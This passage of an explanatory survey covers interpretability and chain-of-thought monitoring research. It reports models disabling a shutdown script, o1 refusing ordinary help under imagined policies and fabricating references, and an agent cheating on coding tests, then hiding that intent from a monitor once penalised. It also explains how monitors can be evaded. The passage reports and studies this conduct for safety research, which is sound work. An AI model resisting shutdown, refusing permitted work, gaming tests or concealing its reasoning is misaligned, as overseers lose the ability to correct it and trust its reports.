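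The team also did not see a sharp divide between its approach and Anthropic's. It praised the applied work of Jack Lindsey's five-person group there, which explores questions freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. It attributed the group's success to good judgement and early access to new models and private training records, and doubted that such an unstructured approach would work for most researchers. Google DeepMind's team had similar access to its own models. When it searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for odd behaviour, it found some awareness of being tested and expressions of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading".

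### Gemini and the shutdown script

The team's clearest example of a simple method replacing a complex one concerned a model that resisted shutdown. The model solves a series of maths problems on a computer, using a command to request each new one. It receives a warning that the computer will shut it down if it requests another problem before finishing the series. The model can find and disable the shutdown script, and some models do so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

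The team wanted to know whether Gemini 2.5 Pro did this because it was misaligned or for some harmless reason. They began by reading its chain of thought, because methods that look inside the network take a lot of resources to apply to such a large model. They found that Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions. It could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it sometimes gave priority to the problems. When the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation.

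Changing the prompt gives better evidence than reading the chain of thought, which can leave out what drove a decision. The change shows that unclear priorities were necessary for the behaviour in this setting, but it does not completely rule out a weak preference for staying switched on that a clear enough order might override. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's team could not examine those models, but speculated that training on coding tasks might make them treat the script as a puzzle to solve.

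Circuit analysis would have been a poor use of resources for the team's question about Gemini. The researchers would have needed to train a replacement for parts of a frontier model, choose which tokens to study in a long passage of reasoning, and still test the resulting hypothesis. Reading the text gave them a hypothesis almost at once. They concluded that neither approach is inherently more rigorous, since both can mislead and need careful tests.

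### Objections to the pragmatic strategy

Some critics thought the strategy would discourage basic science. One commenter argued that nobody could have predicted the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work, so researchers who insist on a route to impact within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. The team conceded that this might be true and that its own members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do. It wanted part of the field to continue such work, but thought researchers already favoured it because they enjoy it. It also described the two-week limit as a point for deciding whether to continue, and allowed more time for research that needs it.

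In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published that same week, Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's 2024 SAE paper, defended the ambitious programme of fully understanding neural networks. He wrote that reports of its death "have been greatly exaggerated", and pointed to progress towards simpler circuits that match a model's behaviour under strict tests. Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, was giving his personal opinion, and his emphasis differed from that of the company, which was relying on chain-of-thought monitoring by then.

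Another objection is that researchers will optimise for the proxy. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpretability takes extra resources but must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so the work that survives is whatever does well in that comparison, even if it explains little. The team had warned of a similar danger. For example, a lie detector that recognises only open admissions could do very well on a benchmark but fail against strategic deception. The team advised researchers to look for such gaps and replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. It also noted that a proxy can test understanding directly, as the search for a secret objective does. These precautions are sensible but depend on researchers noticing the gap, which may be difficult when the goal concerns models that do not exist yet.

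The team preferred to study real models because artificial examples often have quirks that do not carry over. One commenter replied that future models will be more aware of their situation and may deliberately resist simple methods, so a model built to have those traits would be a better guide. If that is right, the success of simple methods on current models is weak evidence of how long they will keep working. The team accepted artificial models for testing one specific trait but doubted that broader study of them would produce lessons that generalise. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which appeared later in December, argues that both camps have recognised something important and missed something.

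### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December, less than three weeks after publishing its strategy, Google DeepMind released a much larger collection of SAEs and transcoders. It covers every model in the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total for the project, according to its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

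The release of Gemma Scope 2 suggests that Google DeepMind had not given up on SAEs, but it is consistent with the team's March decision. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that fundamental research on such tools was no longer a priority and said it hoped the collection would be useful to others. The release mainly applied known methods on a larger scale. It included a training technique that outside researchers could already use to reduce distorted features, and a penalty on features that are active too often, which the team had explored in its March work. Every SAE for a base model also had a version fine-tuned for the chat model, which addressed one weakness that the harmful-intent experiment had exposed.

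Like the original Gemma Scope, the collection saves outside researchers the cost of training their own SAEs, so a company can have good reason to pay for SAEs that others can use even if its own team expects to learn more from other methods. The release includes per-layer transcoders for all the Gemma 3 models, so outsiders can draw attribution graphs for them. It includes cross-layer transcoders, the type Anthropic used for Claude, only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

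## 2024 to 2025: OpenAI turns to reading the chain of thought

On 12 September 2024, three months after publishing its sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 scored 74% and GPT-4o scored 12%. o1's score rose with more training and more time to think. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that the model had learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working.

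The model did all of this in readable text. Earlier chat models had written out their reasoning when users asked them to "think step by step", but that reasoning was part of the answer, so the training that made answers helpful and harmless also shaped the reasoning. That pressure is absent from the chain of thought in reasoning models. As OpenAI later pointed out, training also reinforces whatever text helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. For example, training makes the model more likely to note that a loop ends one step too early if such notes help it fix bugs. It can also reinforce a written plan to skip a task's tests if the model can pass the task that way.

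In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared chains of thought with activations, which it called "large blocks of illegible numbers" that had yielded only simple concepts. The company had direct experience with activations, having studied GPT-4's that same year. It added that researchers did not yet know whether chains of thought accurately reflect a model's thinking, a dispute covered in the next section.

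### Unshaped and hidden

OpenAI decided not to show users o1's raw chain of thought. It argued that monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. Without that training, the chain of thought might contain things OpenAI would not want customers to read, so OpenAI showed them a summary written by another model. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage" as reasons for the decision.

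Willison, who builds software on language models, was unhappy with OpenAI's decision to hide o1's raw reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on that reasoning. Commercial and safety reasons both favoured hiding the text, so we can't tell from the decision alone how much each one mattered. If OpenAI had shown customers the raw reasoning, it would have had a reason to make the text look polite and safe, which could have made it less useful to a monitor.

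In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them in context, and that this made the model harder to trick into breaking them. That is hard to reconcile with leaving the chain of thought alone. OpenAI may have taught the model to think about the rules and then left the chain of thought out of the later scoring, but the announcement does not explain how the two policies fit together.

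### What a monitor does

A CoT monitor is usually an ordinary language model. Its prompt defines the misbehaviour to look for and includes the agent's task, its chain of thought and often its actions and final answer. The monitor returns a verdict or a suspicion score, sometimes with a reason, and software flags scores above a threshold. Korbak and colleagues list three possible responses to a flag: block the output, replace the action with a safer one, or examine the case more closely.

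A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also flags more honest work. When misbehaviour is rare, even a small error rate on honest work can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks and cheats on 100 of them. The rates below are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor:

| Threshold | Cheating caught | Honest tasks flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
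|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 of 100 | 4,995 (5%) | 1.9% |
| Medium | 85 of 100 | 999 (1%) | 7.8% |
| High | 60 of 100 | 100 (0.1%) | 37.5% |

If a share π of tasks involves cheating, and the monitor flags a share *r* of the cheating and a share *f* of the honest work, then the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*). If the agent cheated on half of its tasks, as can happen when it finds a loophole during training, 98.8% of the medium threshold's flags would be correct. The same monitor can therefore work very well in training but produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle after release. The best threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Five thousand false alarms would overwhelm a small team of reviewers but matter much less if the system just asks the agent to try again.

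OpenAI described one of its early tests of such a monitor in the o1 system card of December 2024. The monitor was GPT-4o, prompted to look for deception in o1's reasoning and answers, and it was 92% accurate on a small set of known examples. OpenAI then ran it on 102,443 responses to synthetic ChatGPT prompts, and it flagged 180, or about 0.2%. Wrongly flagging 8% of honest responses would have produced more than 8,000 flags, so the accuracy figure was a poor guide to the false-alarm rate on these prompts, which must have been far below 8%. The number of flags doesn't show how many deceptive responses the monitor missed.

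Many of the flags were also not deception in the ordinary sense. In 91 cases, o1 withheld information to comply with a policy it had imagined. For example, it refused to help with a study plan for a Chinese university because it decided this would be cheating. In 43 cases, it made something up and its reasoning suggested it knew it was doing so, usually when a user asked for references it could not look up. The other 46 were fairly harmless. OpenAI found no case in which o1 set out to deceive a user for any reason other than satisfying the request.

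OpenAI later reported better measurements for GPT-5. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of deceptive reasoning. Deceptive reasoning appeared in 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model, down from about 4.8% for o3. If the monitor flagged that 2.1% of responses, and the 81% applies to the same responses, it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest ones. If a behaviour occurred once in a thousand responses, only about 17% of the flags from a monitor with the same error rates would be correct.

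### Cheating in coding tasks

The most influential evidence for monitoring came from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, which Bowen Baker and five colleagues published in March 2025. They studied a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini during its training. The model received partly finished software projects and had to make all the tests pass, alternating between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files. GPT-4o was the monitor.

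During training, the model discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every project. After each discovery, cheating rose sharply until the researchers fixed the flaw. In one example, the model wrote that it could define a function to skip all the tests, and then did so.

Baker and his colleagues compared a monitor given only the agent's actions with one also given its chain of thought. The monitor with the chain of thought caught far more cheating, and missed almost nothing that the other caught. OpenAI expected this gap to widen as agents' work becomes more complex, since a deliberate bug may be almost impossible to find in 10,000 lines of new code, but a written plan to plant one is easy to understand. The comparison counts only cheating that at least one monitor flagged, so it cannot show how much both missed. It also covers only a kind of cheating that the model had no reason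 to hide.

The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning as cheating. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor now missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the model had learned to keep its intent out of the chain of thought.

To see why this can happen, suppose a model gains one point for passing the tests and loses one if it is flagged for cheating. Cheating openly then earns nothing, honest work earns a point only when it succeeds, and cheating without mentioning it always earns a point. The penalty therefore discourages both cheating and writing about it. If the model can rarely solve a task honestly, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it more easily than it learns to work honestly.

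The experiment shows that a developer can make a monitor less effective by training against it, and that a drop in flags may then mean the agent is hiding its cheating rather than cheating less. The monitor read only the chain of thought, however, and one that also saw the agent's actions could have caught some of the hidden cheating.

### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models. It urged "extreme caution" even with light pressure, because developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. By 2026 OpenAI described avoiding such direct pressure as an ongoing commitment. In practice, graders should score a model's actions and final answers without penalising its reasoning. Developers can still use a monitor to find flawed tasks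 and have another model rewrite the reasoning before customers see it.

A laboratory that follows the rule gives up some immediate improvement to keep its model easier to monitor. In OpenAI's experiment, penalising suspicious reasoning reduced cheating and increased honest solutions. Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably choose to supervise the reasoning if doing so made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

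A laboratory could follow the rule and still shape the chain of thought indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too. If human raters see the reasoning, it can influence how they score the answers. A penalty on length may lead the model to leave out important steps. Even using a monitor to find and fix flawed tasks could shape the reasoning over many training runs, because the remaining loopholes will tend to be ones the monitor missed. The rule removes the most direct cause of hidden reasoning, but a laboratory still has to measure whether its models' reasoning remains readable.

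### OpenAI's theory of change

OpenAI expects AI systems to do work that people can't fully check. Its answer is to use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones that people may not trust. A weaker model may not understand a stronger model's code, but it can understand a sentence in the chain of thought that states a plan to sabotage that code. OpenAI wants this kind of control in case nobody fully solves the alignment problem. In 2025, it called for research into whether chain-of-thought monitoring could become a safeguard that other protections depend on.

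This argument addresses the same danger as Amodei's case for interpretability, a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing another aim. Amodei wanted to look for that aim in the model's internals, while OpenAI is betting that some of it will appear in the chain of thought if the plan is complicated enough. There is some reason to expect this, because long chains of steps in a transformer have to pass through written tokens. Monitoring could still miss the aim if a harmful action needs little reasoning, if the harmful part of the reasoning stays in the activations, or if the model learns to write a harmless-looking version. Korbak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They also warn that a chain of thought with no sign of trouble is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

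Chain-of-thought monitoring suits OpenAI's products. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought for every hard problem because this improves the answer, so the text OpenAI wants to monitor already exists. A sparse autoencoder or cross-layer transcoder has to be trained for a particular model, but a prompted monitor can read a new model's reasoning as soon as the model is ready. However, the monitor needs more computation the more text it reads, while a dictionary of features needs most of its computation at the start. The method works particularly well for agents because between actions they write at length about what they are trying to do, and their actions can do direct damage.

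Chain-of-thought monitoring is less complete in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a system in which a fast model answers most questions and a router sends harder problems to a model that reasons in more depth. When the fast model answers, a chain-of-thought monitor has little or nothing to read. This gap may not matter much if the worst risks come from long and difficult tasks.

### Persona features

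OpenAI kept researching model internals while it worked on chain-of-thought monitoring, which it calls a complement to mechanistic interpretability. In 2025 its researchers published two substantial papers on internals, one of which carried out part of the company's 2024 plan to try features on frontier models.

In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study why GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features to see which ones made it misbehave, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

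The most important feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4o had learned many kinds of characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give it, who also behave badly in other ways.

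The chain of thought provided readable evidence for the same explanation. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to other characters that were not ChatGPT.

The feature also revealed the problem earlier than testing the model's answers did. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the fine-tuning examples were insecure code, or when 25% were subtly wrong health advice. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce the misalignment score of a model fine-tuned on insecure code to 0.1%.

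Google DeepMind had cut back its SAE research three months earlier, but Wang and colleagues at OpenAI became more optimistic about SAEs and reported faster progress with them than with simpler methods. The two results are compatible. Google DeepMind had thousands of labelled examples of harmful requests, which suit a probe. The OpenAI researchers did not know beforehand which concept linked insecure code to general malice, and the SAE gave them candidates to test.

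They were also working on an easy case, as they acknowledge, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it readily, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of fine-tuning. They tested part of the method using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions that revealed the behaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the 100 features whose activation increased most, but someone would have had to recognise them in that list and show that they mattered.

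The SAE had 2.1 million features and was trained on 136 billion tokens of GPT-4o's pretraining text. It had about an eighth as many features as the SAE OpenAI had built for GPT-4, but was trained on more than three times as much text. A company can reuse an SAE on fine-tuned versions of the same model. Wang and colleagues did this, but they thought longer training might change a model too much for a standard SAE to work.

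Researchers outside OpenAI later found similar features in four open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features, which made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Their work combines feature analysis with training-data attribution and supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining.

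### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, six OpenAI researchers, including Leo Gao and Bowen Baker, tried a different way to make circuits readable. Anthropic trains a second network to imitate parts of a finished model. The OpenAI researchers instead trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

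They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with every other part held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When they disabled only the parts in a circuit, performance collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

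The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal forward. This determines which mark the model writes. The explanation includes how the attention head finds the opening mark, which Anthropic's attribution graphs take as given.

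Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and could make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description of a circuit, and the shared mistake suggests that ordinary models may use a similar mechanism.

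Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way or to interpret one fully with the method. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, or to train a sparse counterpart of a larger model for a narrow subject such as deception. In an early test, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary four-layer model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark.

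A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual weights that remain in sparse models, but not in dense models, the kind that companies sell.

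## 2025: do chains of thought show what drove the answer?

A chain-of-thought monitor can only use what the model writes down. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it states what drove the answer. In 2025, three groups published tests of faithfulness whose results seemed to contradict one another.

In April, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues) reported that two reasoning models usually did not mention a hint that had changed their answer. In July, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied tasks too hard to do without written reasoning. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that they found a chain of thought to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative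 Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that it had reworked Anthropic's test with harder hints and found almost no hidden reasoning.

| | Task | What counted as faithful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (Anthropic) | Multiple-choice questions with a planted hint | The chain of thought mentions the hint the model used | 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, on average |
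| Emmons and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Tasks that require written reasoning | The chain of thought reflects the reasoning the task needed | More faithful than on tasks that don't require it |
| METR | Maths problems the model could not solve, with clues it could not work out in its head | The chain of thought shows every major step, or mentions the clue | All but 3 of 21,272 attempts |

### The hint test

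Chen and colleagues asked each question with and without a hint pointing to a particular option. When the hint made the model switch to that option, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. The hints were easy to understand. One said that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer, and others gave the answer in made-up metadata or in the code of a supposed grading function. Copying the answer from grading code without saying so is close to reward hacking, which a monitor is supposed to catch.

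Scores differ widely between hints, which the averages don't show. In Anthropic's earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint designed to invite flattery 60% of the time and one designed to invite reward hacking 0% of the time. METR found that small changes in how it presented a hint also changed such scores. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compares reasoning models with ordinary ones. On the professor hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% and the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%. A model's average on one set of hints is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to another set.

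A model may also switch answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the right answer, the test would have counted those 16 switches as unfaithful, even though the hint hadn't caused them. Chen and colleagues corrected for guessing, but they assumed that a guess was equally likely to land on any option. A model that has ruled out two of the four options will guess the right one more often than that.

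### An easy clue and a hard one

Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice biology question with metadata that lists the answer as A. The model can pick up the answer in a single pass through its layers and then write a plausible argument for A without mentioning the metadata.

Suppose the model gets a maths problem it can't solve, and the metadata gives the answer as the last two digits of 123 × 456 + 789 − 35. To use this clue, the model has to work out 56,088, then 56,877, then 56,842, and keep the 42. If it can't do all of that in one pass, it has to write down some of the intermediate results, and anyone reading its chain of thought will see arithmetic unrelated to the problem.

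The same model could leave its use of the metadata out of its chain of thought on the biology question and include it on the maths problem. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's results and the other two. A chain of thought can omit a small influence that the model can use without working through any steps, and still show the reasoning that a hard task requires.

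METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The problems had whole-number answers, which a model can't easily guess. To measure how far each clue required written reasoning, METR told the model to state the clue's answer immediately, across 100 variations. It called a clue trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and said it required a chain of thought if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested.

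The near-perfect result also depends on a looser definition of faithfulness. When METR required models to mention the clue, as Anthropic had, they often failed even on complex clues. Under the looser definition, a model that shows all the clue's arithmetic but falsely claims to have seen the numbers in a dream still counts as faithful.

METR therefore tested whether a monitor could tell that something was wrong. OpenAI's o3 read the problem, chain of thought and answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had solved the problem honestly. It caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue, and 99% of those where the clue was trivial. Professional red-teamers spent 119 hours writing prompts to make the models hide what they were doing. In one, they told the model to talk like a caveman and "feel" its answers from the trees and stars, but it still wrote out the calculation from the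 clue. The prompts made the chains of thought less faithful on easy clues, but the text was so odd that the monitor still noticed.

These detection rates probably overstate how well the monitor would work in ordinary use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them. The honest attempts came from different prompts and easier problems, and the monitor may have responded to those differences. The monitor also wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest attempts. If one attempt in a thousand used a clue, only about 2.5% of its flags would be correct.

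Google DeepMind's study makes the main finding more convincing, because Emmons and colleagues worked in parallel on different models and used reinforcement learning to try to make those models unfaithful. However, they prompted models to reason between tags in their ordinary output, whereas METR studied the private reasoning of reasoning models. METR expects monitors to do worse on simple behaviours that don't need a long calculation, such as taking an applicant's ethnicity into account when reading a CV, flattering a user, or acting slightly differently during a test.

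### Leaving out a hint and hiding it

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models, and challenged that assumption. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that much of the evidence for unfaithfulness came from hint tests, which treat an incomplete explanation as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced a network's output, so leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the rest is false.

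They first repeated the hint test on three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought didn't mention the hint. They then replaced those chains of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% in one, so the text often mattered, but not always.

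Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it sees question *x* and chain of thought *c*. Adding the hint changes the question to *x*ₕ and leads the model to write a different chain of thought, *c*ₕ. They compared two effects:

- Direct effect: *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*), which adds the hint but keeps the original reasoning.
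- Indirect effect: *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*), which removes the hint but keeps the reasoning written under its influence.

Suppose *p* is 0.10 for the plain question with its original reasoning, 0.25 when the hint is added, and 0.40 when the plain question is paired with the altered reasoning. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so more of the hint's influence comes through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models. For the metadata hint, the direct effect was usually larger. In Qwen 3 32B, a reasoning model, the metadata hint produced reasoning that made the hinted answer less likely.

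This is good evidence that such text is often part of how the model reaches its answer. It is less encouraging for monitoring, because a monitor would see an argument slanted towards the hinted option but not what slanted it.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main result is an estimate of how likely a model is to mention the hint at least once in *k* responses. They sampled 128 responses to each question and counted only those that switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of *n* such responses mention the hint, the estimate for the question is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached about 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. For the other hints, the estimate hardly rose as *k* increased.

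Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model had been using the hint throughout and sometimes lacked the space to say so. But the score can rise steeply even when disclosure is rare. If 10 of 128 responses (8%) mention the hint, the score at *k* = 16 is 0.75, though in practice a monitor usually has only one response to read. They argue that chance disclosure would have produced similar curves for every kind of hint. But chance disclosure would produce a nearly flat curve for a hint that models almost never mention, so the experiment does not settle the question. The language model that judged whether a hint appeared in the text was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. The results of the other tests still held up when Zaman and Srivastava kept only responses that contained no words from the hint.

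### Answers that come before the reasoning

Experiments with probes support the distinction between easy and hard tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares how early a model's final answer can be predicted with a CoT monitor, with a probe on the activations, and by making the model stop reasoning and answer at once. On MMLU, a benchmark that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer could predict the final answer from the start of the reasoning, well before the monitor could, so the model was writing out deliberations about a question it had apparently already answered. On harder questions, the probe and the monitor improved together as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the model needed the text.

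Models can also decide early whether to act. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, and in some cases the probe worked before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model's activations along the probe's direction changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model then often justified the new decision in its chain of thought instead of resisting it. A monitor reading that justification could not tell that the researchers had caused the decision.

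However, a probe that predicts a model's answer does not always show that the model has already settled on that answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a setting in which a probe was no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion, but 85.7% accurate one token before. The probe may only have detected the next word. The problem is not universal, since probes did pick up the eventual answer in a different model and task. It is also less of a concern for the tool-calling experiment, because the probe worked before the reasoning began and steering changed the decision.

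### The joint paper

Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025, between Anthropic's study and METR's. Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. The three senior authors were Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. All 41 signed as individuals, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

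The paper criticises existing faithfulness tests because most use simple questions and do not separate reasoning a model needs to write from reasoning it merely tends to write. It calls for direct tests of whether monitors catch misbehaviour, and for tests of how much a model can do without writing anything down.

Korbak and colleagues also explain why monitorability may be fragile. Developers could lose it by penalising what a model writes, as Baker and colleagues had shown at OpenAI, or by putting indirect pressure on the text. It could also disappear without such pressure. Reinforcement learning on final results no longer ties a model to text that people wrote or judged, and in earlier experiments language models trained this way drifted from readable English. New architectures could let a model reason at length in its activations, so it would not need to write its thoughts. A more capable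 model might also realise that someone is reading its reasoning and learn to disguise it.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding how to train models and whether to release them. For example, if monitorability falls during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. The paper makes no recommendation on whether customers should see the chain of thought. Customers who see it could report problems, but showing it could also create pressure to make the reasoning look safe.

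### OpenAI's 24 environments

In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of tests of the kind the joint paper had asked for. The 13 evaluations cover 24 environments and fall into three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can find the reason for the change in behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
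- Outcome-property tests use a property that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and ask the monitor to predict it.

These tests measure monitorability, not faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain OpenAI's preference for monitorability with the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can follow every step. Conversely, a chain of thought may contain all the relevant information in a form the monitor can't read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate scores for legibility and coverage. Under its rules, reasoning in a different language from the prompt can score zero for legibility and still get full marks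 for coverage.

### The metric

OpenAI scores a monitor by g-mean² = TPR × TNR. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property it is meant to detect, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it leaves alone cases that don't. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating attempts and clears 190 of 200 honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags every case scores 1 × 0 = 0.

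The score does not depend on how often the model misbehaves, which makes it useful for comparing models. *CoT monitorability* (2026) illustrates this with models that are equally transparent but cheat at different rates. If TPR and TNR are both 0.99, g-mean² is 0.98 for each model. The F1 score, a common alternative that combines TPR with the share of flags that are correct, would make the safer model look harder to monitor. It would be about 0.66 for a model that cheats 1% of the time and 0.99 for one that cheats 90% of the time.

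For the same reason, a company cannot tell from g-mean² whether a monitor is practical. In the earlier example of an agent that cheats on one task in a thousand, the low threshold scores 0.90 and the high one 0.60, although a far larger share of the high threshold's flags are correct. A monitor with a TPR of 0.64 and no false alarms also gets the same score as one with a TPR and TNR of 0.8 each, although missing 36% of misbehaviour could be unacceptable in a dangerous setting.

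In intervention tests, a model may give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint, so OpenAI runs each problem 30 times without the intervention and 30 times with it. If the hinted answer appears in 6 runs without the hint and 21 runs with it, its frequency rises by 0.5, from 0.2 to 0.7. About 71% (0.5/0.7) of the hinted answers in the runs with the hint can then be attributed to it, and the metric takes this proportion into account. This addresses much of METR's objection about guessing.

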